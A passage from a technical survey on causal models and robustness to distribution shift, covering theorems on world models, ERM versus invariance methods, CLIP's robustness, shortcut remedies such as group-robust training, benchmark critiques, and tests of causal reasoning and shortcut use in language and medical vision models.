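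*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of tasks, which is closer to how people test AI systems. When the agent sees the whole state, we can approximately infer the effects of its actions, the second of Pearl's three levels, from its choices. We cannot in general infer counterfactuals, the third level. An agent might know that 70% of headaches go away with aspirin and 50% without it, but that does not settle whether a particular headache would have gone away anyway. Nayebi also stresses that good performance can require an agent to learn only the distinctions that its tasks test. A benchmark with mild shifts therefore gives little reason to think that the systems that pass it have learned a full causal model.

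### What kind of model the agent must have

All these theorems prove that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Someone could also reconstruct one from an enormous table that listed the best policy for every shift. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorems therefore do not imply that robust agents need explicit causal reasoning.

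Extracting the model from a real system would be difficult. The number of steps in Ceriscioli and Mohan's procedure grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists recovering causal models from behavior as an open problem, because the procedure in Richens and Everitt's proof relies on unlimited, exact queries to the agent. Developers therefore cannot yet use the theorem to check whether a large AI system has the causal knowledge it needs.

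A robust agent also doesn't have to come from a causal training method. In the inactivity example, records from a thousand more towns with the same habits would not help determine whether inactivity causes illness or illness causes inactivity. Records from one town where a program had made everyone active would be enough, because 30% of people there would be ill in one case and 60% in the other. A model trained on such records by ERM, with the program as an input, would learn the right guess for such towns without an invariance penalty or causal graph.

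Richens and Everitt therefore suggest that training across many environments gives agents an incentive to learn causal models. They add that this incentive is useless if the data cannot distinguish the true model from the alternatives, and they leave open whether current training methods are good enough when the data can distinguish them. So the theorem cannot establish whether larger models and more data will produce robust systems. But it implies that a system can be robust to every such shift only if its data and built-in assumptions are together enough to identify the causal model.

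## Scale and diverse data as a substitute

Richens and Everitt's theorem does not rule out that ordinary training can supply whatever causal knowledge a system needs, as long as the data are varied enough. Many researchers go further. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the computer scientist Olawale Salaudeen describes a trend toward assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use.

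### The coverage argument

The case for scale has three premises:

1. Varied data contain cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.
2. A large enough model can represent a rule that gives the right answer in all of these cases.
3. Ordinary training finds the rule with the lowest average error, which cannot be a shortcut that fails on some of the data.

If all three hold, ERM learns the reliable rule, and nobody needs to know what the shortcut was.

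The argument is strongest when some rule $f^*$ makes no errors in any environment. ERM minimizes $\sum_e w_e R^e(f)$, where $w_e$ is the share of the data that comes from environment $e$. The rule $f^*$ brings this sum to zero, and because errors cannot be negative, any other rule that does so must also make no errors in any environment that supplied data. Telling cows from camels comes close to this case, because the animal's shape determines the answer. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats such "perception tasks" as a standard case and notes that a learner can use the exceptions in the data to avoid the spurious feature.

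*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves a version that also allows for uncertain labels. The paper compares the training data with an ideal dataset in which every label appears equally often under every condition, for example with cows and camels equally common on every background. If the training data include every input in the ideal data, with the same label probabilities, then the features that best predict the label in training are also best for the ideal data, even if cows on beaches are rare in training. If some inputs are missing altogether, the best features for the training data may include a spurious cue or leave out a reliable one.

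This result is about the best possible predictor, and Zhou and colleagues do not study whether ERM finds it. Puli and colleagues' linear model did not find it, because it used the shortcut and memorized the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues' bounds imply that doing this helps a model less when exceptions are common, so the number of cows on beaches in the data matters, as well as whether there are any.

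### Where coverage fails

The argument fails when labels are noisy, because every rule then makes some errors, and ERM may learn the shortcut even if the data include many cases where it fails. In Colored MNIST, color predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments (80% and 90% accuracy against 75%), but it is right only 10% of the time in the test environment. When digit and color disagree, the best rule for the pooled data uses whichever is right more often. The table shows the effect of adding a third training environment of the same size.

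| Third training environment | Color's accuracy in the pooled data | Cue the best rule follows | That rule's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | Color | 10% |
| Color right 70% of the time | 80% | Color | 10% |
| Color right 20% of the time | 63% | Digit | 75% |

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments with these two additions. Accuracy in the worst environment stayed far below typical accuracy with the 70% environment added, but was close to it with the 20% environment. Extra variety helps here only if it makes color less reliable than the digit on average, and someone who doesn't know that color is the problem might easily collect data that doesn't do this.

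Models have trouble with combinations missing from their training data, even when a perfect rule exists. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated 152,064 realistic pictures of four dog breeds in six landscapes. In one of the hardest versions of their test, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches in one training environment and only in snow in the other. Labradors and corgis appear only on mountains in the first environment and only in deserts in the second. The two pairs of breeds swap landscapes in the test pictures.

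A small network trained with ERM got 47% of the test pictures right, where guessing would get 25%. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) got 45%, and the best of the six methods got 58%. IRM's failure is unsurprising because "beach or snow" indicates the same two breeds in both training environments. The relation is therefore invariant in the data, and only a picture of a bulldog on a mountain or in a desert could show that it is spurious.

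Some links between cues and conditions never vary. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis and use chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so more records from more hospitals would contain the same links.

### Effective robustness

To test whether large datasets make models more robust, researchers need a measure of robustness that doesn't just reflect higher accuracy on standard tests. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on a standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

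They therefore compare each model with what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy under shift that ordinary models typically reach at a given standard accuracy, and $\rho$ is the model's effective robustness. Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy score 68% under shift, and those with 90% score 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second has −4.

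A method can have a high $\rho$ without being useful, because it may have lowered both accuracies. So Taori and colleagues also check whether the method raises accuracy under shift compared with the same model without it.

The baseline $\beta$ would mean little if ordinary models were scattered widely, but they are remarkably regular. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and found that, for most of the shifts they studied,

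$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}) + b.$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = -0.4$, a model with 84% standard accuracy gets about 73% under shift, and one with 97.7% gets about 95%. The shift gap shrinks from 11 points to 3, although neither model has any effective robustness.

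One test of this relation used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNetV2, a second test set researchers built by repeating the original procedure. Across 219 models, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy on the stretched scale. It accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on satellite images from later years. On camera-trap images from new locations, it accounted for 88% among models first trained on ImageNet.

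This supports the case for scale, since anything that improves ordinary accuracy will usually improve accuracy under these shifts too. A hospital choosing between two models cares about which is more accurate on its own patients, regardless of their effective robustness.

Slides of breast tissue were an important exception. Models had to spot tumors in slides from a new hospital, which stained and scanned them differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Miller and colleagues found that training first on ImageNet did not make the relation between the two accuracies more regular. Randomly altering the training images reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when labels are noisy and many features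 are irrelevant, models that do better on familiar data can do worse on new data.

### What made CLIP robust

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques designed for robustness did not improve accuracy on natural shifts beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicted. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, the best result came from a model that had used 300 million extra images. Its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points, compared with a predicted 8.6. The researchers concluded that even 1,000 times more data was far from closing the gaps.

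A year later, OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar internal representations, and to give mismatched pictures and captions different ones. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Its accuracy dropped by only about 6 points on ImageNetV2, versus about 12 for most ImageNet models, and it also dropped much less on many other shifts.

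The captions were an obvious candidate for the cause of CLIP's robustness, since they describe what people think matters in a picture. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested them and four other possible causes: the number of images, the kinds of images, the phrases used for classifying, and the matching objective.

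"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" compares two kinds of model trained on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs. The CLIP models were trained on the photographs' original titles, descriptions and tags, recovered from Flickr, and the ordinary classifiers were trained on their class labels. At a given accuracy on ImageNet, both kinds of model were about equally accurate on shifted test sets, and neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

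They then used a dataset of about 15 million Flickr images, on which CLIP does become robust, but removed nearly all the language. They first trained a network on the images alone, then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class.

| Training on the Flickr images | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
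| CLIP with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then simple class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two had similar effective robustness. More than a hundred experiments with different classifying phrases produced no real gain, and neither did training the model to match images with text when the images came from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training images account for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions matter indirectly, because they make it possible to train on a varied collection of images without labeling them by hand.

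Later results mostly agree. In *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), scrambling the word order in captions lowered CLIP's accuracy but left its effective robustness unchanged. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that ordinary classifiers also become more robust when their training images come from more domains. CLIP kept a slight advantage, possibly because captions contain more detail than class labels.

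CLIP was trained without a causal graph or an invariance penalty, so its success is strong evidence that varied data can greatly reduce the damage from natural shifts without either one. CLIP may still have learned a causal model, since these experiments did not test for one.

### More data or larger models?

"Scale" can mean more images of the same kind, more varied images or a larger model, and these have had quite different effects.

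More images of the same kind raise accuracy but not effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as 1/32 of the full set, and the models moved down the line but stayed on it. Reducing the number of classes had the same effect. Miller and colleagues saw the same pattern with random subsets of another image collection. Changing the network's size or the length of training also only moved models along the line. Fang and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, the size of a CLIP model did not affect its robustness. Lynch and colleagues found that larger networks sometimes did better on the dog pictures, but not consistently.

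More varied images can raise a model's effective robustness, but a huge dataset does not guarantee this. Two models trained on the same 300 million images from Google had effective robustness of +1.1 and −0.2 points on ImageNetV2. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a CLIP model trained on the 100 million images most similar to the test sets did about as well as one trained on 200 million. The paper also cites earlier research in which combining two sources of images gave a robustness between that of each source alone, so adding data from a poor source can make a model less robust.

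These findings fit the coverage argument. A larger model can represent more rules, but training doesn't favor the reliable one if the shortcut works equally well on the training data. However, the experiments with random subsets all used datasets no larger than ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues suggest that quantity alone might start to help once standard accuracy is close to its maximum.

### Had CLIP seen the test pictures?

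Researchers designed the usual shifted test sets for models trained on ImageNet, which consists mainly of photographs. One of these test sets, ImageNet-Sketch, contains black-and-white drawings of the same kinds of objects. But CLIP was trained on images from the web, which is full of drawings, so ImageNet-Sketch may hardly be a shift for it.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied this with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. About 3% of the test sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of these sketches, but 35% of those with no similar image there. The researchers then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet photograph was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and they trained a new CLIP model on the rest.

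CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8% when it was trained without near-copies of the test pictures. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would have scored about 14%, so the near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

However, this filter removed a drawing only if it closely resembled a test drawing, so other drawings of dogs, and of thousands of other things, stayed in. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from "renditions" such as drawings, paintings and graphics. They found that at least 7.9% of LAION images, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. A version of LAION filtered for similarity to six test sets still contained about 12 million renditions.

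They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all photographs, and it did much worse on renditions. They concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains.

The result undermines the hope that a model trained on enough photographs would learn what a dog is well enough to recognize a drawing of one. It doesn't contradict the more modest coverage argument, which doesn't predict success on kinds of pictures that are missing from the data. Nor does it matter to someone who only wants a system that works on drawings, because CLIP does work on them. But it does matter for rare settings, since the web has many drawings of dogs but few slides from any particular hospital. The CLIP model that Santamaria and colleagues adapted to African camera-trap images got most American ones wrong.

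### Remedies for a known shortcut

Developers who know which cue is misleading can do better than just collecting more data. The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. It has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and researchers report accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

The simplest remedy is to balance the groups. If 95 of 100 waterbirds are over water, each of the other five can count 19 times as much, so both backgrounds carry equal weight. Doing the same for landbirds makes the background uninformative. Zech and colleagues used the same principle in their balanced set of X-rays.

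Group-robust training instead adjusts the weights as it goes. It minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f)$$

After each step, groups with a high loss gain weight, so the model cannot sacrifice waterbirds on land to improve its average.

This works only if the groups separate the cue from the label. Zhou and colleagues give an example of groups that don't, restated with birds in the table below. The pictures come in two collections, and half the pictures in each show birds over water. A share $w$ of the total weight goes to the first collection.

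| Share of waterbirds | First collection | Second collection | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among birds over water | 100% | 50% | $50\% + 50\%\,w$ |
| Among birds over land | 50% | 0% | $50\%\,w$ |

The difference between the rows is 50 percentage points for every value of $w$, so no weighting of whole collections can make the background uninformative. For the same reason, no weighting of the two hospitals could eliminate coughing in the lung example. Zhou and colleagues' method also changes the weights of individual pictures within each group, and it did better than standard group-robust training when the groups were poorly defined.

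Another remedy is to train a network normally, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer on a small balanced set. The last layer only sets how much weight each learned feature gets. If retraining it is enough, the network must already have learned to recognize the birds but relied too much on the background. ERM therefore fails on such a task largely because it weights features badly, which is more encouraging than if it had never learned the reliable ones.

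Developers can also randomize the cue. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) cut the object out of each training picture and had an image generator paint four new backgrounds around it, such as a lake or a forest. They trained a network to represent all versions of the same object alike, then applied group-robust training. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and two other collections that show objects in varying surroundings.

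| Method | Group labels it uses | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group-robust training | Training and validation | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | Validation | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Randomized backgrounds | Training and validation | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The last two methods performed too similarly on Waterbirds and NICO++ to rank, but randomization was clearly better on MetaShift. How the network used the new pictures also mattered. Accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 89.6% when Yadav and colleagues skipped the step that taught the network to represent the versions alike.

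Knowing the cue seems to help a lot. Without information about the background, the equal-margin losses that Puli and colleagues tested reached at most 78.7% on Waterbirds. However, Lynch and colleagues note that balancing the classes removes most of this benchmark's difficulty. All the networks in the table were also pretrained on ImageNet, so the results are weak evidence about models trained on hundreds of millions of images.

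### Is randomizing a cue an intervention?

In the language of causal models, painting a random background is an intervention. It replaces whatever process linked landscape to species with a random draw, so that

$$P(\text{waterbird} \mid \text{water}) = P(\text{waterbird})$$

in the new pictures. Yadav and colleagues themselves call their method "generative intervention". A defender of ordinary training could call it data augmentation, a routine way of stretching a dataset.

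Whatever its name, it relies on a small amount of causal knowledge from the designer, namely that changing the landscape doesn't change the species.

Balancing relies on the same judgment but can only use existing pictures. It would not help with the COVID-19 datasets, where an X-ray's source perfectly predicted its label. Randomization can create the missing combinations, as long as the edited pictures are realistic.

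The causal judgment matters much more when the cue might influence the label. In the asthma case, intensive care kept many patients alive. If a developer randomized the treatment column of the hospital records, some survivors of intensive care would appear to have survived under ordinary care, although many of them would have died under it. A model trained on the edited records would learn that treatment makes no difference. To get the right labels, the developer would need either a change in how doctors treat patients or a causal model of what such a change would do.

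### Can the benchmarks show a difference?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM matches causal methods on standard benchmarks, but this may reflect a flaw in the benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of them contain no shift that would make a model perform worse for using a shortcut.

The earlier scanner example shows why the line matters. At the training hospital, the scanner's trace was a better cue than the shadow. Suppose several models differ only in how many patients they classify by the trace. The table gives their accuracy at the training hospital and at two possible new hospitals, where the shadow is as reliable as before.

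| Patients classified by the trace | Training hospital | New hospital, trace right 50% of the time | New hospital, trace right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Half | 97% | 72.5% | 96% |
| All | 99% | 50% | 97% |

The models that did best in training do worst at the hospital where the trace has become useless, but they still do best at the other hospital, where the trace is less reliable than before yet still better than the shadow. A benchmark built from this second hospital would show accuracy on the line, and discarding the trace would look like a mistake.

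Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They then audited leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI reports that the audited benchmarks came from DomainBed and WILDS, a second widely used suite. The researchers recommend preferring datasets that don't show this pattern and not averaging results across datasets. For future benchmarks, they suggest looking for datasets that contain natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

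This is a serious objection to using DomainBed as evidence that causal methods are useless, but it can't show that they are useful. If researchers keep only the datasets on which shortcuts backfire, they will find that avoiding shortcuts helps. When most natural shifts resemble the hospital where the trace still works, ERM is the better default, and the benchmark results reflect a real pattern.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the averages conceal many failures. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each of several benchmarks, then used an algorithm to search the shifted test set for a large subset on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse.

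On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between standard and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. On camera-trap images, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 in a subset of about 1,000, which included more animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. On tissue slides, the correlation was clearly negative in subsets that made up about a quarter of one new hospital's images and 40% of another's. In a sketch-recognition benchmark, however, such a subset made up only 6% of the images.

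An algorithm that looks for a negative correlation may find one by luck. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets showed no reversal, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only weak correlations. The reversals are therefore systematic, but that does not prove that shortcuts caused them. Finding the cue would take an experiment like the one in which DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays.

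The methods do perform differently on tests that deliberately reverse a cue. On the dog pictures, where ERM and IRM did about equally badly, two methods that match the distribution of features across environments averaged 71% and 72% over all six versions, compared with 63% for ERM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026) reports a better result for IRM on text, comparing it with ERM on three datasets, each with three kinds of artificial shortcut. IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine cases when the shortcut reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but less accurate in all nine when the shortcut kept working, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

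Which method is better on average depends on how often shortcuts reverse in practice. If IRM gained 30 points when a shortcut reversed and lost 6 points otherwise, it would be better on average once reversals occurred in more than one environment in six.

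## Language models and reward models

Much of the text that language models learn from describes causes. A model trained on medical articles can learn that intensive care keeps asthmatic patients alive, which nobody could infer from the death rates in the hospital records alone. Richens and Everitt proved, under their assumptions, that a robust agent must have learned a causal model. Ordinary training on text might supply much of that model.

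### Learning about interventions from passive data

Pearl argued that passively collected data supply only associations, however many examples there are. A language model learns passively, since it only predicts the next word of text that people wrote, but that text may describe experiments. In the earlier example of inactivity and illness, a report on one town's exercise program would help show which causes which, and a reader could learn as much from it as the people who ran the program.

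In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested how much agents can learn about causal strategies from passive data. Each round of their first experiment had five variables, A to E, linked by a new random causal graph. An expert program set each variable in turn and recorded what changed. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The learning agent trained only by predicting the expert's next action from recordings, without acting itself.

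In every training graph, D had no direct or indirect influence on E, although the two could be correlated. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on D or on variables that acted through D. An agent that had memorized which variables affect E would have failed. The trained agent ran five experiments of its own and then earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations. It had learned a way of finding causes that worked on causal links it had never seen, but it needed to experiment during the test because observing the variables was not enough.

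Researchers tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a text puzzle, objects differed in color, shape and texture, and one of these dimensions, not revealed in advance, determined which object won. The model could alter objects to find out which dimension mattered. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the winning dimension was always one of the same two, such as color or shape. The model could solve new puzzles where the third dimension mattered, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

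These results answer the strongest form of Pearl's objection, because the systems learned from passive data to find and use causes. They do not show that web text is generally enough to learn this, since the causal graphs were small and the first agent learned from a teacher that experimented systematically. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also learn by acting to be more robust.

### Do models only repeat causal facts?

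In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that text contains causal facts but argue that language models merely recite them. A scientist can learn that temperature falls with altitude by measuring both in many places, while a language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error.

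Zečević and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-4, with mixed results. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them right. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 got 61% right and GPT-4 got 92%. They warn that GPT-4 may have seen the questions, since an earlier version of their paper was already online.

Kıcıman and colleagues took a more favorable view in 2023. Lampinen and colleagues describe that work as examining what language models know about real causal relationships and suggesting that knowledge as a starting point for causal analysis. Whether a model is reciting a fact may not matter for robustness. A model that has read about asthma and intensive care can avoid the error in the hospital records just as well as one that discovered the connection itself.

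A language model that relies on reciting what it has read fails when nobody has written the relevant fact down, for instance how a particular hospital assigns patients to its scanners. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) judged that the models of the time could answer questions from existing causal knowledge but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

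### Causal tests in 2026

Newer models score above 90% on CLadder, a widely used test of formal causal reasoning. A program writes the test's yes-or-no questions from causal graphs and probabilities, so developers can generate new ones that no model has memorized. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that the questions contain shortcuts. Many ask whether an intervention would make an outcome more or less likely. A model can nearly always answer these by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. A random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using only superficial features of the questions.

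Clarke and colleagues then removed the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, without which the questions have no definite answer in formal causal reasoning. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without the probabilities needed for the calculation, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Trivial changes could have a larger effect, as when GPT-5.2 went from answering one question correctly every time to almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On CounterBench, a similar test from other researchers, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing.

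This is good evidence that a high CLadder score does not demonstrate causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models cannot reason causally. If the graph rarely changes the right answer, a model that uses the graph will lose little accuracy without it. The random forest also scored 79.1% on CounterBench after training only on CLadder, so the two tests share some superficial cues. The language models' near-chance scores suggest they were not using those cues.

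A test that requires experiments is harder to pass by reciting memorized text. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to repair simulated systems, such as greenhouses and data centers, whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls with realistic names, but the researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so the models could not rely on facts from their training text. A model could run up to 15 experiments before recommending a fix, which counted as a success if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

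The table shows how often three of the models succeeded on five of the nine kinds of system. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 60 systems of each kind. The two GPT models each attempted only six of each kind, three times per system, so their figures are less certain.

| What made the obvious fix wrong | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounder made a harmless reading look like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
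| A selection process had filtered the records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| The correlation pointed in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Two separate causes each needed a fix | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helped one subgroup and harmed the other | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The models thus often overcame misleading correlations in unfamiliar systems, which they could not have done just by reciting facts. They rarely solved problems that needed several fixes at once. Part of the difficulty was keeping track of past results, because on each turn a model saw only its latest result and its own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, it both fixed and correctly explained 56% of systems, up from 41%.

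But a simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for the best model, GPT-6 Astra, so the successes did not require sophisticated reasoning. Experiments can correct a misleading correlation even when the experimenter has no good theory of the system. A model could also answer causal questions well without being good at finding causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored up to 90% on a companion test that specified which effect to look for, but it almost never repaired a failing system.

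### Medical questions without the picture

A model with plenty of causal knowledge may still answer by a shortcut if the shortcut is easier. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, each with one or more medical images. They asked the questions with the images and then without them. They repeated the test on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would get 20% of those right.

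| Model | NEJM, with and without image | JAMA, with and without image | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81%, 68% | 87%, 83% | 66%, 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 65% | 85%, 75% | 67%, 37% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81%, 67% | 85%, 83% | 62%, 38% |

The text may describe the patient well enough for a doctor to make the diagnosis without the image, so a model that answers correctly without it is not always using a shortcut. The results in the last column are more troubling. GPT-4o scored only 3% on those questions without the image, mainly because it often declined to answer, which was more sensible.

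The models could have been remembering published answers. To see what they relied on, Gu and colleagues kept the right answer but replaced the four wrong ones with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 38% to 20%, which suggests it had been using the combination of options rather than just recognizing the right one. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91%, as one would expect when the wrong answers are easier to rule out.

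When the images in 40 questions were replaced with ones that made a different option correct, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. A model that relied on what the image showed should have lost less accuracy, even if some of the new images were harder to read.

These models are more than a year old, but *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists in more recent tests of open models. Across 13 setups, average accuracy was 62.6% with all the information, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. In some questions, for example, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When Wang and colleagues edited the options to remove this difference, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. This is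 fairly direct evidence that length influenced their answers, because a general increase in difficulty would not have pushed them toward the edited options in particular.

The researchers also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which accuracy without the image was only 5.2%. That figure is low partly because one criterion for choosing the questions was how much each depended on its image. *NeuroQA* (2026), a test of how well models understand brain scans, cites a finding by Asadi and colleagues that leading models keep 70% to 99% of their accuracy on medical image questions when the images are missing.

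Everyday pictures can cause similar errors. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of birds and mammals edited to give each animal an extra leg. The models counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time, and the paper concludes that they mostly answered from memory. Mammals have four legs in nearly all photographs, so looking closely would rarely have improved a model's predictions in training. All five models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

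Deciding which details should leave an answer unchanged takes causal judgment. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tests whether a patient's gender affects treatment advice when it should not. Before swapping genders in the case descriptions, it excludes conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, for which gender does matter. Here too, the causal knowledge comes from the designer, but it is applied to the test instead of the training data.

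### Does reasoning before answering help?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They could identify a cue as irrelevant in these steps, but there is little direct evidence on how often they do.

The puzzle experiment with Chinchilla comes closest. Only two of the three dimensions mattered in the worked examples, so a model could have learned to ignore the third. Explanations and reasoning in the prompt helped Chinchilla use the third dimension, and they worked best together. The experiment tested only one model on one kind of puzzle, with a prompt the researchers had selected for good performance.

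Other experiments measure causal reasoning without testing for shortcuts. *C²P* (Bagheri and Alinejad, 2024) describes guiding GPT-4 Turbo through explicit causal steps, which improved its accuracy on an artificial causal test by over 30%. Zečević and colleagues found that worked examples raised GPT-3's score on their causal chains from 45% to 100%. But two other models improved partly by giving the same answer to every question, and always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. The examples also showed the models how to solve the problem, so a good score might only mean they had copied the procedure.

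A model can also reach an answer by a shortcut and then make up reasoning to fit it. Gu and colleagues found correct answers with fabricated reasoning, including descriptions of images the model had never received.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tried to filter out solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose the problem is to count the pens in two boxes of two. Adding the numbers gives the right answer, 4, but with three boxes of five the same method gives 8 instead of 15. Their program turns each worked solution into computer code, changes the inputs to those of similar questions, and keeps the solution only if the code still gives the right answers often enough. The solutions it keeps become examples in the model's prompt.

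They compared this filter with keeping every solution that reached the right answer. For the small model Llama 3 8B, the stricter filter raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.1% on standard school mathematics and from 63.7% to 66.0% on a harder variant. On questions about dates, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 62.8%, but examples written by people raised it to 73.2%. Ye and colleagues report gains of more than 7 points as the test questions moved further from the examples. The filter selects examples before the model answers, so the gains show that sound examples help, but not whether the model reasons causally when it uses them.

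### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a robot or self-driving car learns to predict what an expert would do next, similar to how a language model learns. It can learn a kind of shortcut that more recordings of the same expert may not remove.

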